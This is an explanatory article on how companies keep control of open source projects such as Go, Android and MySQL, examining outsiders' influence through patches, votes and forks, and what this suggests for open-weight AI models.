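# Who steers company-controlled open source projects, and what that predicts for open-weight AI models

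## Who decides what in a company-run open source project

Open source software is software whose authors publish its source code, the text programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Volunteers run some well-known projects, but in a company-controlled project, one company has the final say over what goes into the official version, when new versions are released and what gets built next. Google has that control over Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and Oracle has it over MySQL, a database used by many websites. Outside contributors, who may be volunteers or employees of other firms, also send these projects code, bug reports and proposals. How much they can change a project's direction has long been a question in software, and it now matters for artificial intelligence too, because several companies publish AI models that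 anyone can download and alter.

### What the licence grants

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, one of the founding definitions, lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Nearly all open source programs meet this definition. Users need not ask the developer's permission or tell the developer what they are doing. A program is not free software if its developer can withdraw the licence from someone who has kept its terms. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the standard most companies go by, also forbids licences from ruling out a field of use, such as business or genetic research.

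These rights are strong, but they apply only to one's own copy. The GNU Project clarified that the freedom to distribute changed versions is "not a right to participate in someone else's development project". A user who dislikes a change can remove it from their own copy, but has no power over the version that everybody else downloads. Programmers call that original project "upstream" and the products and versions that others build from it "downstream", and a licence gives people downstream no vote on upstream decisions. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reported a talk in which the lawyer Richard Fontana argued for looking beyond licences to protect software freedom. The lack of a vote upstream is one reason to do so.

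A company can give away all its code and still own the product's name. Both definitions allow a licence to require people to rename their changed versions, and trademark law can have the same effect where the licence does not mention names.

### One patch, from submission to release

Go, a programming language that Google published in 2009, has unusually detailed public rules, so it is a good example for following a patch (a proposed change to the code) from an outsider's computer to a release. Along the way, a company can keep control through the contributor agreement, the roadmap, the test infrastructure, commit rights, paid staff and release timing. The trademark matters only if the outsider gives up and leaves the project.

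The Go project's *Contribution Guide* requires newcomers to sign a contributor agreement, a contract that gives the project's owner broad rights over the code. Google, which does not accept code without a signed agreement, tells contributors that they keep ownership of their work but give the company legal permission to use and distribute it. An older version of Google's *Android Corporate Contributor License Agreement* gave both the company and everyone who received the software a perpetual and irrevocable right to sublicense contributions, meaning to pass them on under further licences. Where an agreement gives this right to the company alone, the company can sell the code under other terms while everyone else stays bound by the public licence.

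Next the outsider has to find out whether anyone wants the change. Apart from trivial fixes, the Go project expects every patch to refer to an issue in its public tracker, and reviewers will discuss the quality of the patch but not whether the change is worth making. Anything significant, such as a change to the language or a new command-line option, must first pass a proposal process. Go uses this process to settle its roadmap, the plan of what a project will build, drop or change, and when. A group of Go team members meets about once a week, looks for consensus in the public discussion, announces a likely decision and usually leaves a week for objections. If the group finds neither a consensus nor a next step, the question goes to three "architects", and if they disagree, to a single arbiter.

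Anyone can join the discussion of a proposal to the Go project, but the team judges whether the discussion has produced a consensus. Under the project's rules, a proposal without consensus normally fails. Outsiders can therefore block a proposal more easily than they can get one accepted, because a determined group can prevent consensus but has to persuade nearly everyone to reach it.

If the idea is accepted, the outsider uploads the patch to Gerrit, the website where Go's reviewers work. Someone with the right permission then starts the "trybots", a cluster of servers that runs the full test suite on several kinds of machine. Contributors can run tests on their own computers, but the patch must pass on the official servers before it can be merged. Reviewers vote +1 if the change looks reasonable, or +2 to approve it for merging. Only "approvers" can vote +2. They have what most projects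 call commit rights, permission to approve or merge changes into the official code. Some outsiders have become approvers, but the Go release team at Google makes that decision, according to the Go Wiki's *Gerrit Access*.

Since 2022 a +2 has not been enough to approve a change. In April of that year Russ Cox of Google's Go team announced that at least two Google employees would have to take part in each change, by uploading it or by voting at least +1. Cox (2022), in *upcoming code review requirement changes*, gave two reasons: protection against attackers who slip malicious code into software that others install, and compliance duties that he could not describe. Dominik Honnef, an outside approver, asked what point a +2 from someone outside Google still had. Alberto Donizetti, another outside approver, wrote that the change "effectively restricts the committer group to Google employees".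 Cox disagreed in part. He said whoever cast the +2 would still do the close reading, and the Google votes would be a quick check for security and related problems.

Both descriptions can be true. An outsider may still judge whether a patch is good, but two outsiders can no longer put one into Go on their own. When another approver, Daniel Martí, objected that the rule showed a lack of trust and would slow down anyone outside American working hours, Cox replied that Martí was largely right and that he himself had spent six months looking for a way to avoid the rule. The decision had come from above the Go team, and the objections did not change it.

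The rule also makes outside contributors wait until paid staff have time to vote on their changes. Alex Brainman, one of the outside contributors who had brought Go to Windows, wrote to the developers' mailing list eight times between July and September 2022 to ask for the missing Google votes. An IBM engineer reported that a patch had sat in the queue for three weeks. These messages don't show how long contributors usually waited, because people write to the list when something has gone wrong. Google's Ian Lance Taylor replied that reminders should not normally be necessary.

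Release timing is the last control over outside contributions. Go works in six-month cycles, and in the second half of each the project accepts only bug fixes and documentation. If an outsider's new feature is approved just after this freeze begins, it waits up to three months to be merged, and then waits for the next release. Go's schedule is at least public and regular, which is not true of every company's project.

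### Why companies open their code and keep the last word

The first motive listed in *Goals of Corporate Involvement*, part of the developer Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, is that organisations that need similar software save effort by building it together. For *What to Share, When, and Where*, Linåker and Regnell (2022) interviewed 20 people at an American media company, a European electronics manufacturer and the Swedish Public Employment Service. The interviewees hoped to share the cost of upkeep, attract engineers, push down suppliers' prices and make their own solution a standard that competitors would have to adapt to. For *Rules of Engagement*, Guizani, Castro-Guzman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people at 17 companies and sorted the motives into the founders' vision, reputation, business advantage and a wish to give back.

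Many of these interviewees ran their employers' open source programmes, so they had reason to speak well of them, and neither study was designed to measure whether outsiders changed anything. The account of business motives is still believable, partly because some of it is so unflattering. A company that wants its own design to become the standard wants other people to use the project, and perhaps to help with it, but not to redesign it.

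The reasons for keeping control follow from the same motives. Linåker and Regnell found that companies worried most about a project's direction when the software was close to what they sold, because outsiders might steer it away from the product. Some companies respond by releasing only part of the code. Sony Mobile, which Linåker had studied earlier, released a multimedia framework so that it would not have to adapt to a rival's, but kept the camera features built on it private. Another option was to give the project to a foundation, a non-profit that holds its name or assets so that no single company owns them, but interviewees saw a risk that a foundation might insist on rules so open that the company would lose control. Large cloud providers add to the worry. *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (Lwin, 2025) argues that their rise has drastically changed the balance of power,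 since a customer can now start a popular open source program on a provider's servers in a few clicks.

The possibility of a fork, a separate version of the project that others develop independently, limits a company's control. Fogel argues in the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* of *Producing Open Source Software* that forks are rare but the possibility of one strongly influences how projects are run. Because followers can copy the whole project and leave, a leader has to govern more gently than if they were stuck, and usually compromises before anyone goes. In his view, even a project with a nominal dictator makes important decisions democratically.

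The seriousness of a threat to fork depends on how easily others could maintain the project without the company that runs it. Copying Go takes minutes, but replacing the engineers who review its patches every day, the servers that test them and the name people search for would take more money than most volunteers have. The threat is probably serious only when other firms depend on the code and can pay people to maintain a copy.

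### Five kinds of influence

"Influence" over a project can mean anything from correcting a typo to changing who controls it, so the same five questions apply to each case below, from Android to the AI models.

1. Did the company accept an outsider's patch? Example: a volunteer makes Go's sine function more accurate for very large numbers, and the fix ships in the next release.
2. Did outsiders begin a feature that the project then took up? Example: outside contributors brought Go to Windows, which its first public version did not support.
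3. Did outsiders get the company to reverse a decision? Example: in 2023 the Go team planned to collect usage statistics by default, met objections, and made the collection opt-in.
4. Do outsiders have a binding vote? Example: the developers of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, can overrule their elected leader by ballot.
5. Can outsiders sustain a viable fork? Example: developers left Oracle's OpenOffice.org in 2010 to start LibreOffice, which still puts out new versions.

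Accepted patches are the weakest evidence that outsiders influence a project, because a company can accept thousands of them without changing its plans. A company reversing a decision after objections is stronger evidence, provided it would not have done so anyway. A vote counts only if the company cannot overrule the result, and a fork counts only if it still has its own maintainers, releases and users after the initial anger has passed.

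Researchers often start from a different number, the outsiders' share of commits (the individual changes in a project's official code), because anyone can compute it from the public history. By itself, it is a poor measure of influence. If outsiders write 40 of every 100 commits but company employees must approve all 100, the outsiders have no final say over any of them. In April 2022, outside approvers on the Go project lost the power to merge a patch without Google. If the same people had kept writing the same patches, the commit share would not have changed.

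Commit counts can also understate outsiders' influence. They leave out cases where objectors defeat a proposal or talk a company out of a plan, and cases where the company gives way before anyone needs to start a fork. The counts themselves are unreliable because they depend on knowing who employs each author, and a contributor to Go may sign up with a personal email address instead of an employer's.

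### Open-weight models

An AI language model runs on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The two main stages of training are pre-training, which teaches the model from very large amounts of text, and post-training, which shapes how it answers, including what it refuses to do. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People who download the weights can train them further and publish a derivative model, much as programmers can publish a changed version of Go. But they have no more say over the company's next official model than Go's users have over the next version of Go, so the history of company-run software projects might be relevant to who shapes a model's values and safety behaviour, meaning what it favours, refuses, warns about or treats as out of bounds.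 The comparison is weaker for outside contributions. The GNU Project defines source code as the form developers prefer to edit, but few developers change a model by editing its weights by hand; they change the data and the training. An outsider who wants a model to refuse more or less therefore can't correct a single line and submit the change.

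## Android: Google develops in private and publishes later

Google develops Android far more privately than Go. The Go team discusses proposals and reviews patches in public, while the Android team writes new versions in a private copy of the code and publishes the source later. The published code, the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), is a working operating system that anyone can alter and install on a device. Samsung, Xiaomi and most other phone makers build on it. According to the project, Google led the group of companies that created Android, and many companies have since assigned engineers to it.

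Most of AOSP carries the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone who changes the code keep the changes private. The main exception is the Linux kernel, whose licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the source. Google could therefore stop publishing new source code for most of Android without breaking any licence, and everyone else could still lawfully use the last version it published.

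### How an outside patch gets in

Google develops each Android version alongside a few "flagship" phones, according to the Android Open Source Project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. The roadmap therefore follows product launches, and Android has no public proposal process like Go's in which outsiders could contest it. Google asks would-be contributors to contact it before they start work and warns that it will reject some kinds of code, such as a complete alternative environment for writing apps in C++.

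An outsider with a smaller change signs a contributor agreement and uploads the patch to Gerrit, the review software that Go also uses. The "owners" of the affected files then review it, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Submit patches*. The contributor's colleagues can review it too, but the project tells contributors that only Google employees can cast the approving +2 vote. Go still lets some outsiders cast that vote.

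A Google engineer who accepts a patch copies it into the internal development branch, the private line of code that becomes the next version of Android. Contributors can't see this branch, and Google doesn't tell them whether it has accepted or rejected a patch, so they have to search later public releases for their own changes.

The Android Open Source Project's *Release lifecycle* describes Google's internal branch as accessible only within the company. But Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025) reports that companies that license Google's apps can see it too. Engineers at those companies also submit patches through a separate review site that the public can't use, according to Android Authority's *Android OS development is going fully private, but Google still wants help* (2025). If these reports are right, a commercial contract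 with Google gives a phone maker more access than a record of good patches gives a volunteer.

Volunteers also have to write their patches against old code. When Google announced the current arrangement, Android Authority expected the public version to lag the internal one by weeks, but since 2026 the lag can be months. If a patch conflicts with Google's internal code, its author has to resolve the conflict with the reviewing engineer without being able to see that code.

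### Less public code, and later

Google's best-known early refusal to publish came in 2011, with Android 3.0, a version for tablets called Honeycomb. Motorola's Xoom tablet went on sale with it, but Google withheld the source code. According to a guide to Android's internals reposted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the Android team had split off a copy of the code to release a tablet version quickly and had paid little attention to whether it still suited phones. The guide's author doubted that the code would ever appear, but Google published it that November in the history of Android 4.0's code. For about nine months, only Google and its partners could build a tablet on the current tablet version of Android.

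By 2025 Google was developing most of Android in its internal branch, including the core framework that apps depend on. It still developed some components in public, such as the Bluetooth software, the build system, the update engine and the tools for running virtual machines. According to the Android Open Source Project, changes approved in the public branch became available to everyone immediately and were then merged into the internal branch. In March 2025 Google moved this work in-house as well, and on 27 March it made the public main branch read-only.

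Google's reason was the work of keeping two branches in sync. In an example from Android Authority, a patch that let the screen magnifier enlarge the keyboard added an entry to the end of a list of accessibility settings. The list had a different length in the internal branch, so the two versions conflicted and an engineer had to reconcile them. Moving everything into the public branch would also have removed this work, so it doesn't explain why Google kept the private one. Google's FAQ defends private development by saying that devices take more than a year to bring to market, and that neither manufacturers nor app developers want to keep up with unfinished work. But they could have ignored a public branch, so commercial secrecy probably played a part. Android Authority's reporter had found an early mention of the unreleased Pixel 10 phone in the public code a week earlier, though he doubted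 that such leaks had prompted the change.

App developers and phone users lost little. People who read the code to see what was coming lost more, including some of their influence, because outsiders can't object to a plan until they know about it. Silicon UK's *Google Brings Android Development In-House In Major Shift* also said that less notice of coming changes would give developers and users fewer opportunities to challenge Google.

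The 2025 change did little harm to the makers of custom systems, who use Google's code to build replacements for the system that came with a phone. GrapheneOS, which concentrates on privacy and security, and LineageOS, which supports many phones that their manufacturers have stopped updating, both build from finished releases and had little use for the main branch. Later that year, Google began to restrict the finished releases too. In June it published Android 16 without the device files for its Pixel phones, the only phones GrapheneOS then supported. In September it sent out the first quarterly update to Android 16 but did not publish the source until two months later, as heise online's *Android* (2026) reported.

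In January 2026, Google cut the number of source releases from four a year to two, in the second and fourth quarters. A spokesperson told Android Authority that this would simplify development and give platform developers more stable and secure code (*Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026). Google still updates its own Pixels every quarter. The developers of LineageOS, a custom Android system, built version 22.2 on the source of the March 2025 quarterly release. Under the new schedule Google publishes no source for a March release, so a project that wants those features has to wait for the next source release.

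Custom systems still get urgent security fixes, as Google has kept publishing monthly patches on a separate branch. According to heise online, these patches have become smaller because Google now fixes only high-risk flaws right away and leaves the rest for quarterly updates.

### Google's apps and the contracts that come with them

A company can change AOSP however it likes and sell a phone that runs it, but it needs Google's permission to include Google's Play Store. Only devices that pass Google's compatibility programme, which checks that they can run standard Android apps, are eligible. This shared standard lets an app developer write one version and expect it to work on thousands of models, though Google both sets the standard and owns the store.

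Until the European Commission intervened, Google's contracts went much further than testing each device. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Distribution agreements required manufacturers that wanted the Play Store to install Google Search and the Chrome browser as well.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements allowed manufacturers to install Search and the Play Store only if they promised not to sell any devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
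- Revenue share agreements gave manufacturers and mobile networks part of Google's advertising income if they did not install a rival search service on an agreed set of devices.

The anti-fragmentation agreements did most to hold back forks. A manufacturer could not try a fork on one cheap tablet and keep the Play Store on its phones, because the agreement covered every device it sold. Amazon used its own version of Android, Fire OS, on its tablets from 2011. The Commission found that the agreements had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, even though the Apache licence allowed it.

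In 2018 the Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. In 2022 the EU's General Court struck out the part of the decision about certain revenue share agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal by Google and its parent company Alphabet, so that fine stands. The court upheld the finding that the anti-fragmentation agreements could shrink the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's position, and it let stand the General Court's rejection of Google's justifications for those agreements.

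Google had already changed its terms for Europe in October 2018. Manufacturers could sell phones running Android forks there alongside phones with Google's apps, but had to pay to license the apps. Regulators won this change after years of investigation and a fine.

### The developer verification rule

In August 2025, Google vice-president Suzanne Frey announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025) that Android would soon accept only apps whose developers had verified their identity with Google. The rule covered apps from the Play Store, other stores and websites on all certified devices, which are the phones and tablets that have passed Google's programme. Google would begin enforcing it in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand it globally from 2027.

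Frey argued that anonymity lets criminals return with a new fake app as soon as Google removes the last one. Google had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on the Play Store, which had required developers to verify their identities since 2023. This shows that the internet is a riskier source of apps, but not how much of the difference comes from identity checks, because Google also reviews the apps in its store. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand had praised the plan before most developers heard of it.

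Other developers were angry. The campaign site Keep Android Open objected that people who had never dealt with Google would have to pay it a fee, accept its terms, hand over a government identity document and list their apps. F-Droid, a store for free and open source apps, called the rule an "existential" threat because it could not make its volunteer authors register, and registering their apps itself would mean taking over the right to distribute them. The campaigners argued that Google already scans apps for malware regardless of who wrote them, and that criminals can register too while dissidents often can't. The disagreement over security is about how hard it is for someone Google has banned to get another identity.

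In *Android developer verification* (November 2025), Matthew Forsythe, who manages app safety at Google, promised two changes and credited both to feedback. Students and hobbyists would get an account for sharing apps with a small number of devices, and experienced users would get an "advanced flow" for installing unverified apps. The account was hardly a concession, since Frey had already announced a separate one for students and hobbyists in August. The advanced flow was new, and it was the more important change for people who install their own software.

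Forsythe (2026) gave the details the following March in *Android developer verification*. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms again with a fingerprint, face or PIN. After that the phone accepts unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely, though it still shows a warning for each one. Google designed the delay to protect people being pressed by a scammer over the phone to install something immediately. The limited accounts would require no fee or government document and would cover up to 20 devices. In *Google tries to calm backlash over Android developer verification*, Biometric Update treated the package as a response to the protests.

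The protests continued, and the developers of NewPipe, a popular open source app for watching YouTube, refused to register and told their users how to get around the restrictions (Mehta, 2026, *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*). Keep Android Open complained that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, a private Google component, so Google can tighten or remove it without updating the operating system. The campaign's slogan that there is "no opt-out" has been wrong since August 2026, when Google began releasing the flow (TechRepublic, 2026, *Google Tightens Android Sideloading*). But the complaint about Play Services shows why contributors to AOSP had so little influence over this decision. Google put the flow in a component outside the public code, where outsiders can't submit patches.

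Google also narrowed the first stage. Frey had said that from September 2026 any app installed in the four countries would need a verified developer, but by the summer Google had limited the requirement to participating stores, according to Android Developers' *Android developer verification*. The rule took effect on 30 September in seven of them, including Google Play and the stores run by Samsung and Xiaomi. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites an earlier poll by the same Android news site in which 82% of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open. The respondents were the site's readers, so the figure describes enthusiasts rather than the billions of people who use Android phones.

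The narrowing was temporary. *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Google will extend the rule to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and reaching every other source of apps over several months. Google also raised the limit on hobbyists' accounts from 20 devices to 50. By Google's count, registered apps make up more than 99% of installs on Android. That helps explain why Google could keep the registration requirement, because the developers who refuse to register account for a very small share of installs.

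### Features that outsiders began

Google has also adopted large pieces of work that started elsewhere. The most important is probably SELinux, a security system that confines each program to what a central policy permits, even if an attacker has taken the program over. The US National Security Agency developed it for Linux and published a version for Android in 2012. Google added it to AOSP, shipped it in 2013 in a mode that only recorded violations, and enforced it throughout the system from Android 5.0 in 2014. Outsiders thus helped decide what a company's product forbids, and people who wanted a say in an AI model's safety behaviour would be asking for something close to that.

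Phone makers have done the same on a smaller scale. Samsung contributed technology to Android 5.0 from Knox, its system for separating work and personal data. Sony supplied the code for LDAC, which sends higher-quality sound over Bluetooth and became part of Android 8.0 in 2017. All three contributors, a government agency and two large manufacturers, had paid engineers who could work on a feature before knowing whether Google would accept it. Their proposals also made Android safer or more attractive to buyers without threatening Google's business. Android Authority described outside contributions as minimal compared with the total volume of changes, but judged some of them valuable.

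### The five kinds of influence

Google accepts outside patches, but it alone approves them and never tells contributors what it decided. Outsiders have still had some effect on Android's direction by starting features that Google later built in, such as SELinux.

The verification dispute is the best test of whether outsiders can reverse a Google decision, and they softened this one without reversing it. Without the protests, Google might well have offered experienced users no way around the rule on the phone itself, since Frey's announcement mentioned none. But Google kept the registration requirement and still decides how difficult the exception will be to use. It has also not reversed its decisions to develop in private and to publish twice a year.

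Nobody outside Google has a binding vote, and the research firm VisionMobile ranked Android the least open of eight projects in its 2011 Open Governance Index.

Android's forks are harder to judge. GrapheneOS and LineageOS have their own maintainers, releases and users, so they pass the test for a viable fork, but they depend on Google for most of each new version and are delayed whenever Google publishes late. Amazon had the money to maintain a fork and sold it on its own devices. Huawei did the same after American trade restrictions cut it off from Google's apps in 2019, and later replaced the Android code with its own system. None of the four gained any influence over the Android that Google ships to everyone else.

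## MySQL: outside contributors under Oracle's ownership

Most of Android is under a licence that lets anyone keep their changes private. MySQL is under a stricter one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), and only its owner, Oracle, can sell the whole program on other terms. That right makes Oracle money and is also why outsiders can't simply contribute a fix to MySQL.

### Two licences for one program

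The GPL is a "copyleft" licence. Anyone may use, change and sell the program, but whoever distributes it, or a product built from its code, must offer recipients the source under the same licence. This condition doesn't affect most websites, because they run MySQL on their own servers and don't distribute it. A firm that wants to ship MySQL inside a closed product, such as accounting software, can publish its own code, choose another database or buy a second licence, without the copyleft condition, from MySQL's owner. MySQL AB, the Swedish company that created MySQL, built much of its business on offering the program under both licences, which is called dual licensing.

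Only someone with sufficient rights to every line can sell that second licence. Suppose a volunteer fixes a bug with 20 lines of code and publishes them under the GPL. MySQL's owner may use them in the free edition, but not in a copy it sells on other terms, because the volunteer never agreed to that. The owner would have to write its own fix or maintain two versions of the program. It avoids this problem by getting the rights in advance through a contributor agreement. Oracle's *Contributing to MySQL* lists a signed agreement as a requirement for submitting code. The agreement makes Oracle joint owner of the copyright, so contributors can keep using their own work and Oracle can sell it.

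MySQL AB did not own InnoDB, the component that stores data on disk and recovers it after a crash. It needed a contract with InnoDB's owner, the Finnish company Innobase, to sell InnoDB commercially. In 2005 Oracle, then a competitor of MySQL AB, bought Innobase, and MySQL AB had to renew the contract with Oracle.

Oracle's contributor agreement keeps some outside code out of MySQL. A company that competes with Oracle may not want to contribute code that Oracle can sell in a closed product when nobody else may do the same with Oracle's code. A fork can copy anything Oracle publishes under the GPL, but Oracle can't add the fork's improvements to a program it also sells in a closed version unless their authors sign the agreement.

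A company that forks MySQL doesn't get Oracle's freedom to choose the licence. Levin (2026) explained in *How VillageSQL does open source* that his company's fork, which lets other developers add extensions, has to use the GPL because MySQL does. VillageSQL's contributor agreement asks for a licence to the code rather than ownership of it, according to Preuss (2026) in *Village News*.

The copyleft condition doesn't apply to cloud services, since a provider that runs MySQL for its customers isn't distributing it. Amazon can therefore keep private its improvements to Aurora, its MySQL-compatible service. Oracle does the same with HeatWave, its own cloud version. It also offers a paid Enterprise Edition and the free Community Edition. Oracle has stressed that the same engineers develop MySQL and HeatWave. If so, work on the cloud service takes time away from the free program.

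### From MySQL AB to Oracle

Sun Microsystems bought MySQL AB in 2008 for about $1 billion. In April 2009 Oracle, which sold the leading proprietary database, agreed to buy Sun and with it MySQL, the best-known open source database. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation of the deal that September.

The dispute was partly about whether the GPL could protect MySQL from an owner with a reason to neglect it. Eben Moglen, a law professor who had helped write version 3 of the GPL, argued at Oracle's request that the licence was enough, because anyone could continue developing the code. Richard Stallman, the author of the original GPL, disagreed in a letter he signed with two campaign groups. He argued that sales of commercial licences had paid for MySQL's development and that a fork could never sell them. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, had by then left Sun and started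 a company that worked on a fork, so his interest was partly commercial. He wanted Oracle to sell MySQL or loosen its licence, and his petition drew tens of thousands of signatures.

On 14 December 2009 Oracle published ten five-year commitments. It promised to release future versions of MySQL under the GPL and to improve the free edition whenever it improved the paid one. Each year for three years, it would spend more on MySQL research and development than the $24 million Sun had spent in its last financial year. It would also keep open the interface through which other companies' storage engines, components like InnoDB, plug into MySQL, and set up advisory boards for customers and storage engine makers.

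The Commission cleared the deal without formal conditions in January 2010. It took Oracle's pledges into account and reasoned that PostgreSQL, another free database, could replace MySQL for many users, and that forks might too.

None of Oracle's ten commitments gave outsiders commit rights, a vote or a view of work in progress. It also didn't promise that the free edition would improve as much as the paid one. In 2011 it started selling some additions only to Enterprise customers, such as a thread pool, which helps a server handle many simultaneous connections. This was consistent with the wording of the commitments, which expired in early 2015.

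### MariaDB

Widenius's fork, MariaDB, began in 2009, before Oracle completed its purchase. Its developers made it a drop-in replacement for MySQL, so a website could switch without rewriting its software. Fedora and openSUSE, two versions of Linux, made it their default in place of MySQL in 2013, and Debian did so in 2017. MariaDB still has its own developers, users and releases, including four maintenance releases on 16 November 2026.

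Moglen was therefore right that the code could survive a dispute with its owner. Stallman's point about funding also holds, because MariaDB can't sell closed licences to the code it took from MySQL. Its development depends on companies that pay developers for other reasons, mainly MariaDB plc, which sells products and support based on the fork.

The MariaDB Foundation, set up in 2012, looks after the project, but it was still not easy for outsiders to see who held power in it or to gain power themselves. In *Influence Is Not Ownership*, an interview with Zicari (2026), the foundation's chief executive, Anna Widenius, credited MariaDB plc with enormous investment in the engineering but conceded that outsiders found it much harder than insiders to see who was responsible for what and how contributors gained authority. The project did not publish a governance framework until August 2026 (Aleksandrova,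 2026, *MariaDB Foundation Newsletter*), when the fork was 17 years old.

### Fewer commits and fewer names

Julia Vural is an engineering manager at Percona, which sells services for MySQL and publishes its own version, Percona Server. Her analysis of MySQL's public history, *Analyzing the Heartbeat of the MySQL Server* (Vural, 2025), found that annual commits fell from about 22,360 in 2010 to 4,730 in 2024. The number of contributors per quarter rose from about 82 at the end of 2009, just before Oracle took over, to 135 in late 2017, then fell to about 75 in the third quarter of 2025. Both measures had peaked before Oracle's ownership, with more than 26,000 commits a year in 2006 and 2007 and 198 contributors in one quarter of 2006.

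So there was no exodus when Oracle took over. The later decline is large, but commit counts are a crude measure of it. Fixing a comment counts as much as adding a feature, and a team that combines its work into fewer, larger commits appears to slow down. Vural suggested that MySQL may have matured, or that investment may have moved to the paid products, whose code isn't public.

Her contributor figures are weaker evidence. She identified people by name, so two people with the same name counted as one contributor. She also called them "committers". In Git, which stores the code's history, the committer is whoever applied a change, and that can be an Oracle engineer applying an outsider's patch. If she counted committers in this sense, her figures leave out some outsiders. Either way, she didn't separate Oracle's staff from everyone else, so her figures measure activity in the public code but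 not how much of it came from outside Oracle.

Percona also stands to gain when customers doubt Oracle. InfoQ's *MySQL Repository Analysis Reveals Declining Development and Shrinking Contributor Base* reported the results without repeating the count. But Vural published her scripts, so others can repeat it. Soon afterwards, she also defended Oracle against a more serious accusation.

In January 2026 people were sharing a graph that showed no commits to MySQL's GitHub repository after October 2025, and some concluded that Oracle had abandoned the database. Vural (2026), in *Separating FUD and Reality*, explained that Oracle develops MySQL in private repositories and copies the code to GitHub when it releases a version. Three releases that month had already filled the gap in the graph. The correction is more believable because it comes from a competitor. Sergei Golubchik, a longtime MariaDB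 developer, commented that the blog post behind the graph had described a long decline, not a halt in Oracle's work. Vural's figures support that description.

Her explanation also shows what contributors were up against. Like Android's, they couldn't see the code that the company's engineers were working on.

### The open letter

In autumn 2025 Oracle moved MySQL into its cloud division and cut the MySQL staff by roughly half, according to *An Open Letter to Oracle* (Tkachenko, 2026). Masiero reported in *No more trust in Oracle* that about 70 people lost their jobs that September, including Tomas Ulin, the vice-president of MySQL engineering. Oracle was also keeping some new features, such as functions written in JavaScript, for paying customers. InfoQ noted that the database company PlanetScale had forked MySQL to add vector search, which many AI applications need to find records by similarity,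 and that Meta maintained a fork with several additions.

Developers, users and companies met in San Francisco in January 2026 and in Brussels shortly afterwards. On 17 February Vadim Tkachenko, a co-founder of Percona, launched an open letter on their behalf. They complained that Oracle developed MySQL behind closed doors, disclosed so little about security fixes that users could not check whether a flaw affected them, and would not make clear how many people it would assign to the database. heise's *Can MySQL still be saved?* (2026) counted nearly 200 signers. The list later passed 500 names, including many former Oracle contributors.

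The letter offered Oracle three ways to share control:

- Oracle would lead a foundation and keep strategic control, while other companies took on part of the maintenance.
- Other companies would set up and run a consortium, with Oracle as a partner and board member. They would negotiate the right to use the MySQL name for non-profit purposes.
- An independent body would promote MySQL, organise events and hold Oracle to its promises, without any role in Oracle's own decisions.

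The first proposal required little of Oracle, which would have kept its say over strategy and received help with the work. The signers could carry out the third proposal without anyone's permission.

Percona and VillageSQL presented the letter to Oracle on 5 March. LinuxInsider's *Oracle Declines Community Proposal for Neutral MySQL Foundation* reports that Oracle declined to take part in a foundation but repeated that it was committed to transparency. That account comes from Tkachenko. Oracle did not answer the reporter's questions, so its reasons are unknown. One may well have been its income from dual licensing, which a foundation that owned the code or the name would have put at risk, although the first proposal left both with Oracle.

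The signers went ahead without Oracle and announced the OurSQL Foundation on 27 May (Howard, 2026, *OurSQL Foundation Launches to Guide MySQL's Open Source Future*). Tkachenko became its president. The board also includes Peter Zaitsev, another co-founder of Percona, and Ulin, who had moved to VillageSQL. An engineer who runs a database team at Alibaba, which maintains its own MySQL fork, told The Stack that he had joined in a personal capacity.

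The foundation closely resembles the letter's third proposal. It plans public bug tracking and a public log of security patches, and in November it held a free online conference, *DuckDB × MySQL Day* (OurSQL Foundation, 2026). It can't merge patches into MySQL, schedule releases, or use the MySQL name as its own.

### Oracle's governance model, clause by clause

Oracle announced its own plan in late June. Oracle's *MySQL Community Governance Model*, in the version from July 2026, divides authority as follows.

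| Decision | Who makes it at first | How outsiders could gain a part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving minor changes | Committers whom Oracle nominates from its own staff | Typically 5–10 accepted contributions, then agreement among existing committers |
| Approving major changes to one component | Project leads whom Oracle nominates from its own staff | Typically 30–50 good contributions to that component, then nomination by a current lead |
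| Approving changes across components, and releases | Oracle, as "core project lead" | Experience with large changes; no number given |
| Strategic direction | Steering Committee whose first members Oracle nominates | Community elections for non-Oracle seats after two years |
| Licences, trademarks and legal matters | Oracle | None |

Nomination is the most important clause because the initial committers, who all work for Oracle, choose the next ones. A volunteer with ten accepted patches still needs their consensus. The thresholds are only "typical indicators", so reaching them guarantees nothing. In Go, by contrast, outside approvers can still cast the approving vote on a patch.

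Outsiders can receive commit rights only for extensions, connectors, plugins and other parts outside the server's core. In a post published after the July release of MySQL 26.7, Oracle (2026) described a future in which people develop most new features as separate components without needing Oracle's permission. This would give outsiders real freedom, particularly if the component interface became good enough for features that now have to go into the core. But Oracle would still control the core and the interface that every component depends on.

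Under the merging rules, committers, including Oracle's staff, may not approve or merge their own changes. If a contributor and a reviewer disagree, the dispute goes to the project lead and then to the core project lead, whose decision is final. Oracle is the core project lead, so it has the final say when an outsider appeals against an Oracle employee's decision. The Steering Committee has no part in this procedure.

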